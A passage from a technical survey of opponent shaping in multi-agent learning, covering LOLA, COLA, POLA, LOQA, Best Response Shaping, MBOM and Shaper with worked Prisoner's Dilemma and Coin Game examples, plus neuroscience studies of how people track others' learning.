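When *j* plans, it treats these estimates as fixed and takes its best action. After cooperating, it expects $1 + 4p$ from defecting once and $3p$ from cooperating again, so defecting gains it $1 + p$ this round. In the next round, however, it expects *i* to cooperate with probability $q$ instead of $p$. Each lost cooperation is worth 3 to *j*, so the discounted loss is $2.7(p - q)$. Cooperating forever becomes the best plan once this loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to $0.7n \geq 3$, so at least five consistent responses of each kind are needed.

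| $n$ | *j*'s estimate after cooperating | *j*'s estimate after defecting | Price of one defection minus its gain | *j*'s best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 | always defect |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.77 | always defect |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.40 | alternate |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.18 | alternate |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.03 | alternate |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.07 | always cooperate |

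To foresee the switch, *i* needs only *j*'s tallies, preferences and planner. Both agents see the same rounds, so *i* can keep the tallies itself if it knows their starting values. At $n = 4$, *i* can run *j*'s update once for each of *i*'s possible moves. If *j* has just cooperated and *i* answers with cooperation, *j*'s first estimate rises from 0.83 to 0.86 and *j* switches to steady cooperation, though only by a margin of 0.007. If *i* answers with defection, the estimate drops to 0.71. Agent *i* would then have to answer seven more of *j*'s cooperations with cooperation before *j* switched, assuming *j*'s other estimate stayed the same. Agent *i* cannot foresee this delay if its simulation leaves out *j*'s learning rule.

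In a real game the two tallies don't grow evenly, because a *j* that keeps defecting learns nothing about how *i* would respond to cooperation. If *i* always copies *j*'s previous move and *j* starts by defecting, *j* defects for the first five rounds. By then it has seen four punishments and expects so little from defecting again that it tries cooperating, even though it still thinks cooperation has only a 50% chance of being rewarded. It alternates between the two moves until round 11 and cooperates from round 12 on. Agent *i* can predict this sequence before the first round.

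Once *i* can do that, it can also pick its moves for what they teach *j*. This is opponent shaping.

### Why the simulation needs the learning rate

The same phases of defection, alternation and steady cooperation appear when two learners play each other, as in Demekas and colleagues' model. Each player keeps a tally for every combination of last round's outcome and their own next move. Each tally starts with half a count for cooperation and half for defection, and after each round the player adds the learning rate, $\eta$, to the count for what happened. The players plan one round ahead and choose moves using expected free energy, a quantity from active inference that in this game equals the expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertain outcomes.

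The players alternate between cooperating and defecting because, when they first try cooperating, they have learned only what follows mutual *defection*. Their tallies for defecting after mutual cooperation are still at the starting values, so defecting looks attractive again. They defect, return to mutual defection, and then cooperate again. Each cycle adds one observation that defecting after mutual cooperation leads to mutual defection, until defecting there no longer looks attractive and they stop.

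The conditions from which Demekas and colleagues derive their formulas seem to imply that the switching ends three times as late as it starts, whereas they report one and a half times. The players have to learn the same thing twice from the same starting point, and during the switching they can learn it only every other round. With the paper's illustrative learning rate of 0.3, the conditions give nine observations before the switching starts and nine more, spread over 18 rounds, before it ends.

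These times depend on *j*'s learning rate, so a modelling agent could have *j*'s payoffs, tallies and planner exactly right and still predict the phases at the wrong times if it had the learning rate wrong. If the rate were 0.2 instead of 0.3, *j* would first cooperate after 13 observations instead of nine.

The timing matters more when two players have different learning rates. The faster learner tries cooperating first, while the slower one is still defecting. The faster learner gets the worst payoff, which makes it less willing to cooperate again, and the slower one gets the best payoff, which gives it a new reason to defect. Both go back to defecting until they are ready to cooperate in the same round. Demekas and colleagues found that for many pairs of learning rates this never happened, because each new observation changes the accumulated counts less than the one before. Similar rates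 generally helped, but the successful pairs formed an irregular pattern, so a small difference did not guarantee cooperation. When the players chose with some randomness, a wider range of pairs reached cooperation, since an accidental cooperation can break the run of defections.

Agent *i* could also infer $\eta$, but it would then have more candidates to consider. The first switch narrows $\eta$ considerably. With these payoffs, a player that first cooperates after exactly nine observations must have an $\eta$ between about 0.28 and 0.31. But *i* gets this evidence only after the switch it wanted to predict.

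Simulating the tallies also gives predictions for situations that *j* has never been in. Demekas and colleagues took a player that had settled into cooperation, turned off its learning and matched it with a partner that moved at random. The player had only seen rounds in which both players made the same move, yet it consistently defected after rounds in which their moves differed. It did so because its tallies for those situations were still at even odds, which lead it to defect.

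### Anticipating a gradient step

Many artificial agents learn by gradient ascent, adjusting the parameters of a policy a little at a time in whichever direction raises their expected total reward. An agent that does this while treating everyone else as fixed is called a "naive learner". *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learning rule for an agent *i* that expects its partner *j* to be a naive learner. Under LOLA, *i* maximises its value against the policy that *j* will have after one more learning step, rather than against *j*'s present policy.

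A small game with one number per player makes the difference clear. Agent *i* chooses $x$ and *j* chooses $y$, and their payoffs are

$$V_i = 2y - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad V_j = xy - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2.$$

Agent *i* gets more reward when $y$ is high, but choosing a positive $x$ reduces its reward. Agent *j* does best by setting $y$ equal to $x$. If *i* ignores *j*'s learning, it sees no benefit from a positive $x$, so it chooses $x = 0$. Agent *j* matches this with $y = 0$, and both get zero reward.

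Now let *i* anticipate one step. The slope of *j*'s payoff in $y$ is $x - y$, so with a step size of 0.5 *j* will move to $y + 0.5(x - y)$. Putting that into *i*'s payoff gives

$$2\left[y + 0.5(x - y)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 = y + x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

which is largest at $x = 1$. Once $y$ has followed $x$ to 1, *i* gets 1.5 and *j* gets 0.5.

The gain comes from treating *j*'s new policy $y$ as something that depends on $x$, and predicting $y$ alone isn't enough to produce it. Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, in which an agent predicts its partner's next step and then responds to the predicted policy. In the small game, such an agent would compute the new $y$, treat it as fixed and choose $x = 0$ as before.

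Looking one step ahead also captures only part of the benefit. If *i* looked ahead to where $y$ finally settles, it would maximise $2x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ by choosing $x = 2$, and both players would get 2. With one step of lookahead, if it thought *j*'s step size was 0.1, it would choose only $x = 0.2$.

The general rule has the same structure. Write $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ for the parameters of the two policies and $\eta$ for *j*'s step size. LOLA maximises

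$$V_i(\theta_i,\, \theta_j + \Delta\theta_j), \qquad \Delta\theta_j = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_j} V_j(\theta_i, \theta_j).$$

Foerster and colleagues replace *i*'s value after the step with a straight-line approximation and differentiate it, which gives the update

$$\Delta\theta_i = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i + \delta\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta_j} V_i\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_j} V_j,$$

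where $\delta$ is *i*'s own step size. The first term is what a naive learner would do. The second multiplies how much *i* gains from a change in *j*'s policy by how much *i*'s policy alters the direction of *j*'s learning. In the small game these two factors are 2 and 1, so the update stops at $x = 2\eta$, or 1 when $\eta$ is 0.5.

### What LOLA needs and what it achieved

To compute the second term, *i* must know *j*'s policy parameters, payoffs and step size, and *j* must learn by gradient ascent. Agent *i* doesn't need *j*'s transition model, because the rule takes *j*'s gradient from the actual game. This gradient would be wrong for a *j* that learns by imagining the consequences of its actions and has mistaken beliefs about them.

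Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which *i* has no access to *j*'s parameters. Instead, *i* finds the parameters that make *j*'s recent actions most probable and uses those. For a neural network, this can't recover *j*'s actual parameters, because many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

The other difficulty is computing the derivatives. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities, and each player's expected total has an exact formula. In a larger game, *i* has to estimate the derivatives from sampled play. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes, keeping both policies fixed during each batch. The estimate of the mixed derivative is noisy because it multiplies random quantities from both players' action histories. To anticipate a partner that also uses LOLA, *i* would need third derivatives,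 whose estimates are even noisier.

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. With exact derivatives, the average rewards per round were as follows.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
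|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA, which expects a LOLA partner | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Two naive learners almost always ended up defecting. Two LOLA agents usually arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In a separate set of 50 runs, they did so 81% of the time with exact derivatives and 66% with sampled ones. A LOLA agent did better than the naive learner it was shaping, but the naive learner also did better than it would against another naive learner. Trying to beat a LOLA agent by reasoning one level deeper than it does made both players slightly worse off.

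Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies. Picking up coins regardless of colour would give 50%, so most of the cooperation depended on direct access to the other agent's parameters.

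These were the first results to show cooperation emerging because agents shaped each other's learning, and much of the later work tried to solve problems that Foerster and colleagues had left open. LOQA and model-free opponent shaping, for example, are attempts to shape a partner without such computationally demanding derivatives.

### When each agent expects the other to be naive

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner. If two LOLA agents play each other, both are wrong.

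Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, studied this problem partly with a simple game called Tandem. Players choose $x$ and $y$ and try to make their losses as small as possible:

$$L_i = (x + y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_j = (x + y)^2 - 2y.$$

Each agent benefits from raising its own number, but the square of the total, $(x + y)^2$, is added to both agents' losses. Naive learners with small steps settle at a point where $x + y = 1$. If they stop at $x = y = 0.5$, both have a loss of 0.

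Two LOLA agents start at that point with a step size of 1. Agent *i* assumes that *j* is a naive learner and will lower $y$ to compensate if $x$ goes up, so it raises $x$ by 4. Agent *j* makes the same assumption about *i* and raises $y$ by 4. The total goes from 1 to 9, and each player's loss goes from 0 to 72.

One remedy is to let *i* expect a LOLA step instead of a naive one. If *j* does the same, *i* must expect a step from an agent that expects a LOLA step, and so on. This is nested simulation of learning rules instead of beliefs. In Tandem with a step size of 1, each further level makes things worse. From the same starting point, the recommended step grows from 0 for a naive learner to 4, 12, 28 and 60. Nesting helps when the steps are smaller. Willi and colleagues measured the gap between the step each agent expected and the step the same rule would really take. At a step size of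 0.1, the gap fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth level, but at a step size of 1 it rose from 128 to 131,072.

Their own method, COLA, skips the nesting and looks directly for a pair of learning rules that are right about each other. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the steps that the two players take from any given position, and $\alpha$ is the step size, the rules must satisfy

$$f_i = -\alpha\, \nabla_{\theta_i} L_i(\theta_i,\, \theta_j + f_j), \qquad f_j = -\alpha\, \nabla_{\theta_j} L_j(\theta_i + f_i,\, \theta_j).$$

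Willi and colleagues represent each rule with a neural network and train both networks at thousands of sampled positions until the two sides of each equation are nearly equal. This method needs only second derivatives, and in Tandem it worked at step sizes where the nested version diverged.

Players can still be pushy when they predict each other's steps correctly, however. For Tandem with a step size of 1, one solution, which can be checked by hand, is for both players to take the step $1 - (x + y)/2$. Starting from a total of 1, each moves by 0.5, and they stop at a total of 2. If x and y were equal at the start, each player's loss rises from 0 to 2, even though each predicted the other's step correctly. Researchers had suspected that LOLA's pushiness came from its false assumption about the other player. Willi and colleagues proved that the pushiness can persist when the assumption is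 true.

The equations can also have more than one solution. In Tandem, a second pair of rules has both players take the step $-2 - 2(x + y)$. An agent following the first rule would mispredict a partner following the second, so even if both agents require consistency, they need a way to reach the same solution. In practice, the trained networks found similar rules across runs.

With large steps, COLA did better than LOLA in some games. In one game, player 1 splits $10 either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and player 2 can reject the uneven split, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA regularly reached the even split, though with small steps every method ended at 8 to 2. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with large steps, COLA learned a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total, even though its two networks were still noticeably inconsistent about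 each other's steps. With small steps, all the methods ended in mutual defection.

COLA requires even more information than LOLA. Each agent needs the other's payoffs, parameters and gradients, and the other must also be using a COLA rule. If *i* has to infer all of this from behaviour, it may find a pair of rules that are consistent with each other but based on an incorrect model of the other agent.

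### Policies that look the same but learn differently

Suppose that, in the earlier small game where *j* chooses $y$, *i* has worked out *j*'s current $y$ from behaviour. Agent *i* still has to decide how *j* represents that number. *j* might store $y$ itself, or it might store a parameter $z$, where $y = 2z$. Both descriptions fit everything *j* has done so far.

They imply different next steps for *j*. If *j* takes a gradient step of size 0.5 on $z$, the slope of its payoff in $z$ is $2(x - y)$, so $z$ changes by $x - y$ and $y$ changes by $2(x - y)$, four times the step that *i* would predict if *j* stored $y$. A LOLA agent that assumes *j* stores $z$ will choose $x = 4$ instead of 1. If *j* really stores $y$, it will eventually follow to $y = 4$, and *i*'s payoff will be $8 - 8 = 0$, while *j* gets 8. By assuming the wrong units, *i* loses everything that it hoped to gain by shaping *j*.

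*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same thing happens in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With well-tuned settings and policies stored as a plain table of probabilities, LOLA always found tit-for-tat when the game rewarded mutual cooperation. LOLA never found it after the researchers re-expressed the same table through an invertible change of coordinates. When neural networks represented the policies, LOLA found tit-for-tat only if the reward for cooperating was high enough.

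Their alternative, POLA, measures the size of a learning step by how much it changes behaviour. Agent *i* assumes that *j* will choose the new policy $\pi_j''$ that minimises

$$L_j(\pi_i'', \pi_j'') + \beta_{\text{in}}\, D(\pi_j \,\|\, \pi_j''),$$

where $\pi_i''$ is the policy *i* is considering for itself. The penalty $D$ grows with the difference between *j*'s old and new action probabilities, and $\beta_{\text{in}}$ sets how heavily it counts. Agent *i* then chooses $\pi_i''$ by minimising its own loss after *j*'s response, plus a similar penalty on its own change. Parameters don't appear anywhere in these formulas except through the policies they produce. Zhao and colleagues prove that two descriptions with the same behaviour lead to the same update, as long as each minimisation has a single best answer. *i* can then use whatever kind of model it likes for *j*'s policy.

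This removes only the arbitrary part of the uncertainty about *j*. If the real *j* takes ordinary gradient steps on a neural network, its next step depends on its weights, and a rule that ignores the weights will sometimes mispredict it. But *i*'s plans no longer change wildly with a detail that *i* can't observe. *i* still has to choose $\beta_{\text{in}}$, which plays much the same role as the learning rate.

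The two minimisations usually can't be solved exactly, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them with repeated gradient steps. They tested this approximation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, using recurrent neural networks that could respond to the whole history of play. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner that always defected. LOLA agents often ended up defecting permanently. In a 3×3 Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score, while LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. Inferring the partner's policy from its actions made little difference to POLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a small difference in the Coin Game.

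POLA needs more sampled play, because for each of its own small steps, *i* must simulate several of *j*'s and collect new episodes every time. If *i* takes $M$ steps and simulates $K$ of *j*'s for each one, a single update takes $M(K + 1)$ batches of episodes. With 100 outer steps and 2 inner ones, that is 300 batches. POLA also leaves the earlier problem unsolved, because two POLA agents still make false assumptions about each other. COLA's rules agree with each other but, unlike POLA's, depend on how each policy is parameterized.

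### Evidence that people track each other's learning

Some evidence suggests that people also simulate each other's learning steps, though not by differentiating anything. In the usual model of simple reward learning, a person keeps an estimate of what an option is worth and corrects it after each outcome by a fraction, the learning rate, of the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose you see someone who expects 0.6 from a slot machine get nothing. You simulate their learning step if you work out that their prediction error is −0.6 and that, with a learning rate of 0.25, they will now expect 0.45.

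Suzuki and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2012 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Participants made choices for themselves in one task and predicted someone else's choices in another. *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain near the midline, tracked participants' own reward prediction errors. It also tracked the errors the other person would have experienced, according to a model that simulated that person's learning. Activity in higher regions of the prefrontal cortex tracked the difference between what the other person chose and what the participant had predicted.

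The first of these errors updates the simulated person's estimates as that person would, so it corresponds to running *j*'s learning rule. The second signals to the participant that the simulation itself was wrong, so it corresponds to inferring *j*'s preferences and beliefs from its behaviour. A simulator of a learning partner needs both, and encouragingly, they seem to involve different parts of the brain.

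Later studies broadly support the role of the ventromedial region, but many of them measure how people respond to others' outcomes, which is slightly different from simulating how others learn. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which this region responded to reward prediction errors whether the reward went to the participant or to someone else. Kumaran, Warren and Tranel (2015), in *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, found that patients with damage there had a specific difficulty in learning from outcomes they had only observed. This is stronger evidence than brain imaging that the region is necessary for such learning. But a person can learn from someone else's winnings just by noting which machine pays, without thinking about that person's mind. Suzuki and colleagues'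 prediction task gave people a reason to model the other person's estimates as well as their own.

Other studies place the signals elsewhere. In *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults*, errors about observed outcomes correlated with activity higher up in the prefrontal cortex, more strongly in adults than in children. According to *Social learning through prediction error in the brain*, neurons in a nearby region of monkeys' brains respond to a partner's mistakes. There is also a simpler explanation for some of the behaviour. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* argues that seeing someone choose an option works like a small reward, raising the value the observer puts on that option. Such an observer would come to copy the other person without simulating their learning.

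Researchers at University College London later asked how people keep another person's learning separate from their own. Participants watched a stream of outcomes and tried to track both a drifting probability and another player's belief about it. Some outcomes were visible to both players and some only to the participant. In other trials, the other player saw an outcome that the participant knew was false. To do well, the participant had to keep two sets of estimates, each based on different evidence.

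Each participant trained with two such players. One shared half of the trials with the participant and the other shared an eighth. A day later, 40 people did the task again in a scanner, now sharing a third of the trials with each player. With the player who had shared more, their behaviour fitted a model in which the two sets of estimates leaked into each other:

$$B_{\text{self}} \leftarrow B_{\text{self}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, e_{\text{other}}$$

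Here $B_{\text{self}}$ is the participant's own estimate, $e_{\text{self}}$ and $e_{\text{other}}$ are the two prediction errors, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the leak. The full model also lets memories fade. For the player who had shared less, a model without the leak fitted better. The scans were consistent with this. A program could identify whose prediction error an activity pattern reflected for that player, but not for the other one. People whose patterns for the two errors overlapped more also tended to show more leakage in their behaviour.

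This kind of leakage is a risk for any simulator that reuses its own machinery. If *i* simulates *j*'s learning with the same networks it uses for its own, it has to stop *j*'s mistaken updates from changing its own beliefs. Someone who has shared most experiences with another person may be right to keep one set of estimates for both of them until the other person sees something different.

The program's accuracy in classifying the patterns differed between the two players, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The analysis pooled several brain regions, so it provides little evidence about where the separation happens. The prediction errors concerned surprising events, not rewards. The researchers acknowledged that participants might have treated the task as following two random numbers, without thinking about another mind. The other players were real people who had finished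 their part on an earlier day, so participants could follow their learning but not influence it.

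## Cheaper substitutes for simulating the learning step

LOLA and POLA both differentiate through *j*'s simulated learning steps. But agent *i* only needs to know how *j*'s behaviour will change when *i* changes its own policy, and it can estimate that without simulating each learning step.

### Shaping the other agent's action values

Most learning agents come to favour actions that have led to high reward. *LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this tendency, assuming that *j* chooses by a softmax over the values of its actions, with a precision of 1. When *i* changes how it responds to *j*'s actions, it changes their value to *j*, and so how often *j* will take them.

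Take the opening round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. Agent *i* opens with even odds, then cooperates with probability $p$ if *j* has just cooperated and $q$ if *j* has just defected. To keep the sum short, let *j* move at random after the first round. Defecting now gains *j* 1.5 on average. In the next round, *i*'s cooperation is worth 3.5 more to *j* than its defection, so

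$$Q_j(C) - Q_j(D) = -1.5 + 0.9 \times 3.5\,(p - q) = -1.5 + 3.15\,(p - q).$$

If *i* ignores *j*'s moves, then $p = q$ and *j* cooperates with probability 0.18. If *i* shifts slightly towards reciprocity, with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$, the probability rises to 0.30. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, it reaches 0.73. Agent *i* can work out which way to shift without knowing *j*'s parameters, step size or optimiser.

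In larger games, *i* estimates the values from play. For the action that *j* took, it adds up the discounted rewards that *j* received afterwards, which gives $\hat{Q}_j$. For the actions that *j* didn't take, it uses a value network, $Q_j$. The predicted probability of *j*'s action is

$$\hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s) = \frac{e^{\hat{Q}_j(s, a_j)}}{e^{\hat{Q}_j(s, a_j)} + \sum_{a' \neq a_j} e^{Q_j(s, a')}}$$

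Because *i*'s later moves affect $\hat{Q}_j$, this probability has a derivative with respect to *i*'s parameters $\theta_i$. Agent *i* then updates its policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_i \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \big( \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) + \log \hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s) \big)\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage, or how much better things went for *i* than it expected. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second encourages those actions of *j* that turned out well for *i*, by making them pay better for *j*. The update needs only first derivatives, and *i* can compute it from games it has already played.

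LOQA therefore keeps *j*'s preferences and a simple planner, but replaces *j*'s transition model and learning rule with the rewards *j* really gets. It treats *j* as if it already knew how *i* responds, so *i*'s predictions will be wrong if *j* is slow to learn this. For example, the *j* that believed *i* cooperates half the time regardless would keep defecting until it had seen enough evidence otherwise, while LOQA's formula predicts an immediate change. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't shape an agent that doesn't act on its action values. It also requires a fixed list of actions, and their standard version gives *i* access to *j*'s own value function, although *i* could use an estimate instead.

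In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, about 15 minutes of training on one Nvidia A100 GPU produced a policy close to tit-for-tat. Its probabilities did not reach 0 or 1, partly because a softmax cannot output exactly either value. The agents also became less likely to retaliate once they cooperated all the time, because they no longer encountered defections to learn from.

The Coin Game is a harder test because cooperating and defecting take several moves. On a 3×3 grid, LOQA agents earned an average of 0.30 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, they averaged −0.05, and POLA agents −0.03. Aghajohari and colleagues give the training time as 2 hours on an A100, against 8 hours for POLA. (Their appendix gives 15 minutes, apparently for runs with much smaller batches.)

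The difference grew on larger grids, where an agent has to take more steps to punish a theft and is less likely to discover by accident that punishment works. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three runs of each method on grids from 3×3 to 7×7, using the same hardware. They counted a run as strong if its agents did well against each other and lost little to an agent that always defects. Every LOQA run met this standard on grids up to 6×6, and two of the three did at 7×7. No run of POLA or M-FOS (described below) met it on any grid larger than 3×3. LOQA also reached lower standards at least ten times faster than either of the other methods.

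LOQA's lead is large enough to be convincing even if its exact size is in doubt. The researchers ran the two older methods with their published settings on every grid, without tuning them for the larger ones. They also set the strong standard high because LOQA did so well on large grids. Each LOQA agent trained against current and past versions of itself, so its partners learned in the way it assumed. The results are therefore weaker evidence about partners that learn differently.

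### Training a network to give the best response

LOQA developed from Best Response Shaping, a more elaborate method by many of the same researchers (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024). POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so a partner that optimises for longer may find a way to exploit it. *Best Response Shaping* tested this in the Coin Game by running Monte Carlo tree search against POLA agents. The search, which looks for good moves by playing out many possible continuations, earned more than it would have by cooperating fully.

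Their remedy is to train *i* against an approximation of the best possible response. A second neural network, which they call the "detective", learns to earn as much as it can against varied policies, made by adding noise to past versions of *i*. Because the detective takes *i*'s current policy as an input, *i* can differentiate through the detective's choices to find how changing its own policy would alter the response.

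A policy with thousands of parameters is awkward to give a network as an input, so the detective instead learns about *i* from simulated games. For each action available to it, the detective simulates an opponent that takes that action first and then moves at random, and records this opponent's total reward against *i*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the two totals would differ by $-1.5 + 3.15(p - q)$, so the detective can infer from them how strongly *i* rewards cooperation.

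This approach still uses *j*'s preferences and assumes that *j* has finished learning and learned well. *i* no longer has to simulate many learning steps, but it has to train another network and run extra games to supply that network's inputs. If the detective is poor at finding the best response to some policy, *i* may settle on that policy because of the detective's error.

Aghajohari and colleagues report that an opponent using tree search cooperates fully with agents trained in this way. But if *i* trains only against a rational partner, it may fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. A rational partner tolerates some selfishness if cooperating is still worthwhile, and *i* learns to rely on this leniency. The researchers therefore add games in which *i* plays against itself. They prove that in symmetric games, this part of the training is equivalent to sharing rewards, so some of the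 cooperation comes from an added incentive and not from shaping.

### Imagining how the other agent will adapt

The methods so far apply during training. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) designed an agent (MBOM) to adapt during play to opponents it had never met, without knowing how they learn. MBOM first plays against a range of training opponents. From these games it learns an environment model, which predicts the next state and both players' rewards, and an imitator, which predicts *j*'s moves from *j*'s past behaviour.

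The imitator is the level-0 model of *j*, and it will be out of date if *j* is learning. To anticipate the change, *i* does the following:

1. It imagines many sequences of moves for *j* in the environment model, while its own simulated moves respond to the level-0 prediction.
2. It picks out the first move of the sequence that earns *j* the most.
3. It adjusts a copy of the imitator to make such moves more likely, which gives the level-1 model.
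4. It repeats the process from the level-1 model to get level 2, and so on.

Agent *i* then predicts with a weighted mixture of the levels, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees *j*'s moves. The actual program smooths the weights over the last ten observations. If three levels start with equal weight and predict cooperation with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, one defection by *j* changes the weights to about 0.08, 0.62 and 0.31. The mixture's predicted probability of cooperation then falls from 0.57 to 0.38.

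Like the nested MDP, this method mixes levels of reasoning. The nested MDP starts from random play, but this method starts from what *j* has actually done, so the levels don't have to build on unrealistic behaviour. The method keeps *j*'s preferences and treats learning as a move towards a better response, whatever algorithm produces it. It needs *j*'s rewards, which *i* can derive from its own in a zero-sum or fully cooperative game. In any other game, *i* must be able to observe them while it collects its training data.

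Yu and colleagues tested it in two competitive games. In the Triangle Game, two players move among three landmarks, and the best place for *i* depends on where *j* is. In the football game, which runs in a simulator, *i* is a goalkeeper facing one shooter. *i* played against 30 opponents that never changed, 30 that kept learning by ordinary reinforcement learning, and 30 that predicted *i*'s next action and responded to it. The table gives *i*'s average score in the Triangle Game and its win rate in football.

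| How *i* predicts *j* | Triangle, fixed *j* | Triangle, learning *j* | Triangle, predicting *j* | Football, fixed *j* | Football, learning *j* | Football, predicting *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | −13.29 | −18.42 | −20.51 | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| Imitator only | −1.14 | −3.23 | −7.10 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 55.7% |
| Imitator plus imagined levels | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
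| *i* is told *j*'s real action | 0.96 | −0.11 | 0.82 | 59.8% | 52.0% | 67.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any model of *j* at all. Imagined levels add nothing against a fixed opponent, because there is no change to anticipate. They help most against opponents that predict *i*, where they close about half of the remaining gap to perfect prediction in the Triangle Game and nearly three quarters of it in football. A version of LOLA did worse than the agent with no prediction in five of the six comparisons. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on an estimated gradient, which didn't distinguish clearly between opponents.

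The amount of computation depends on the number of levels and how far ahead *i* looks. It grows in proportion to the number of levels, because each extra level repeats the imagination once. With five actions, *j* has 125 possible sequences if *i* imagines the current move and two more, and 15,625 if it imagines five more. The program only samples from these sequences, but the number of samples it needs for the same accuracy grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. In the experiments, it looked two moves ahead in the Triangle Game and five in football. According to an appendix to *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, using two, three or four models (counting the imitator as the first) worked about equally well, because errors in the lower levels accumulate in the higher ones.

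The same appendix shows that the weights don't reliably indicate how *j* thinks. Against a fixed opponent, the imitator should end up with most of the weight, but it often didn't. The imitator had trained on different opponents and had only 100 episodes to adjust, so a mixture with the wrong levels sometimes fitted better. Inaccurate weights are acceptable if *i* only wants to predict the next move.

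The method is harder to use with more opponents because it treats them all as one joint opponent with a common purpose, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each opponent added. It still did well when a single prey had to avoid three predators, especially when the predators were predicting its moves. In the Coin Game, the method scored 8.2 and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 7.9, a difference well within the spread of the results. But that version of the game rewarded both players for their joint total, so neither had a reason to defect, and we can't infer from the result whether the method can shape a selfish partner.

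### Learning to shape by trial and error

An agent can also learn to shape others without explicitly modeling how they learn. Lu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS). They treat *j*'s whole learning history as one long game, in which the state consists of all the players' parameters and each move sets *i*'s policy for the next episode. One part of the agent plays the ordinary game, and another part chooses how the first part plays.

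In 2024, Khan and colleagues simplified this with Shaper, a method that uses one recurrent network for both jobs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the network needs two kinds of memory. It has to remember the current episode to play a strategy such as tit-for-tat. It also has to remember earlier episodes, because only comparing episodes shows how *j* is changing.

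In each training trial, *i* plays many episodes with a new partner *j*, which updates its policy after every episode. During the trial, *i* keeps its parameters fixed and updates only its memory. At the end, it adjusts its parameters to increase its reward over the whole trial. Giving up reward in an early episode can therefore increase *i*'s total if it makes *j* easier to deal with later. LOLA can't account for this because it considers only *j*'s next learning step.

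Once play begins, each decision takes only one pass through the network, with no simulation of *j*. The heavy computation happens during training instead. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extends Shaper to groups of three to five players. Each trial lasts for 1,000 episodes of 100 choices, so it takes 100,000 rounds to find out how well one version of the shaper works. The search keeps a population of 100 versions, so one generation takes 10 million rounds even if each version plays only one trial. By comparison, if *i* knows *j*'s learning rule, it can compute the effect of one learning step from a few thousand episodes.

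This approach keeps no separate record of *j*'s preferences, beliefs or learning rule. Any information about how partners learn is spread through the network's weights, so *i* can't swap in new payoffs for *j* as it could in a partial simulation. If *j* learns much faster than the partners used in training, or in a different way, *i* may also have to retrain the network.

Shaping is particularly difficult in groups. Souly and colleagues placed one Shaper among naive learners in four games. In most of them, the group as a whole did better than with a LOLA agent, but this benefit shrank as the group grew. With three players, the Shaper exploited the others in every game. Adding more Shapers didn't reliably help. In the group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total reward was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. When Shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining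 naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In games where most players have to cooperate for anyone to benefit, Shapers coordinated only in groups of three.

### Shaping between language models

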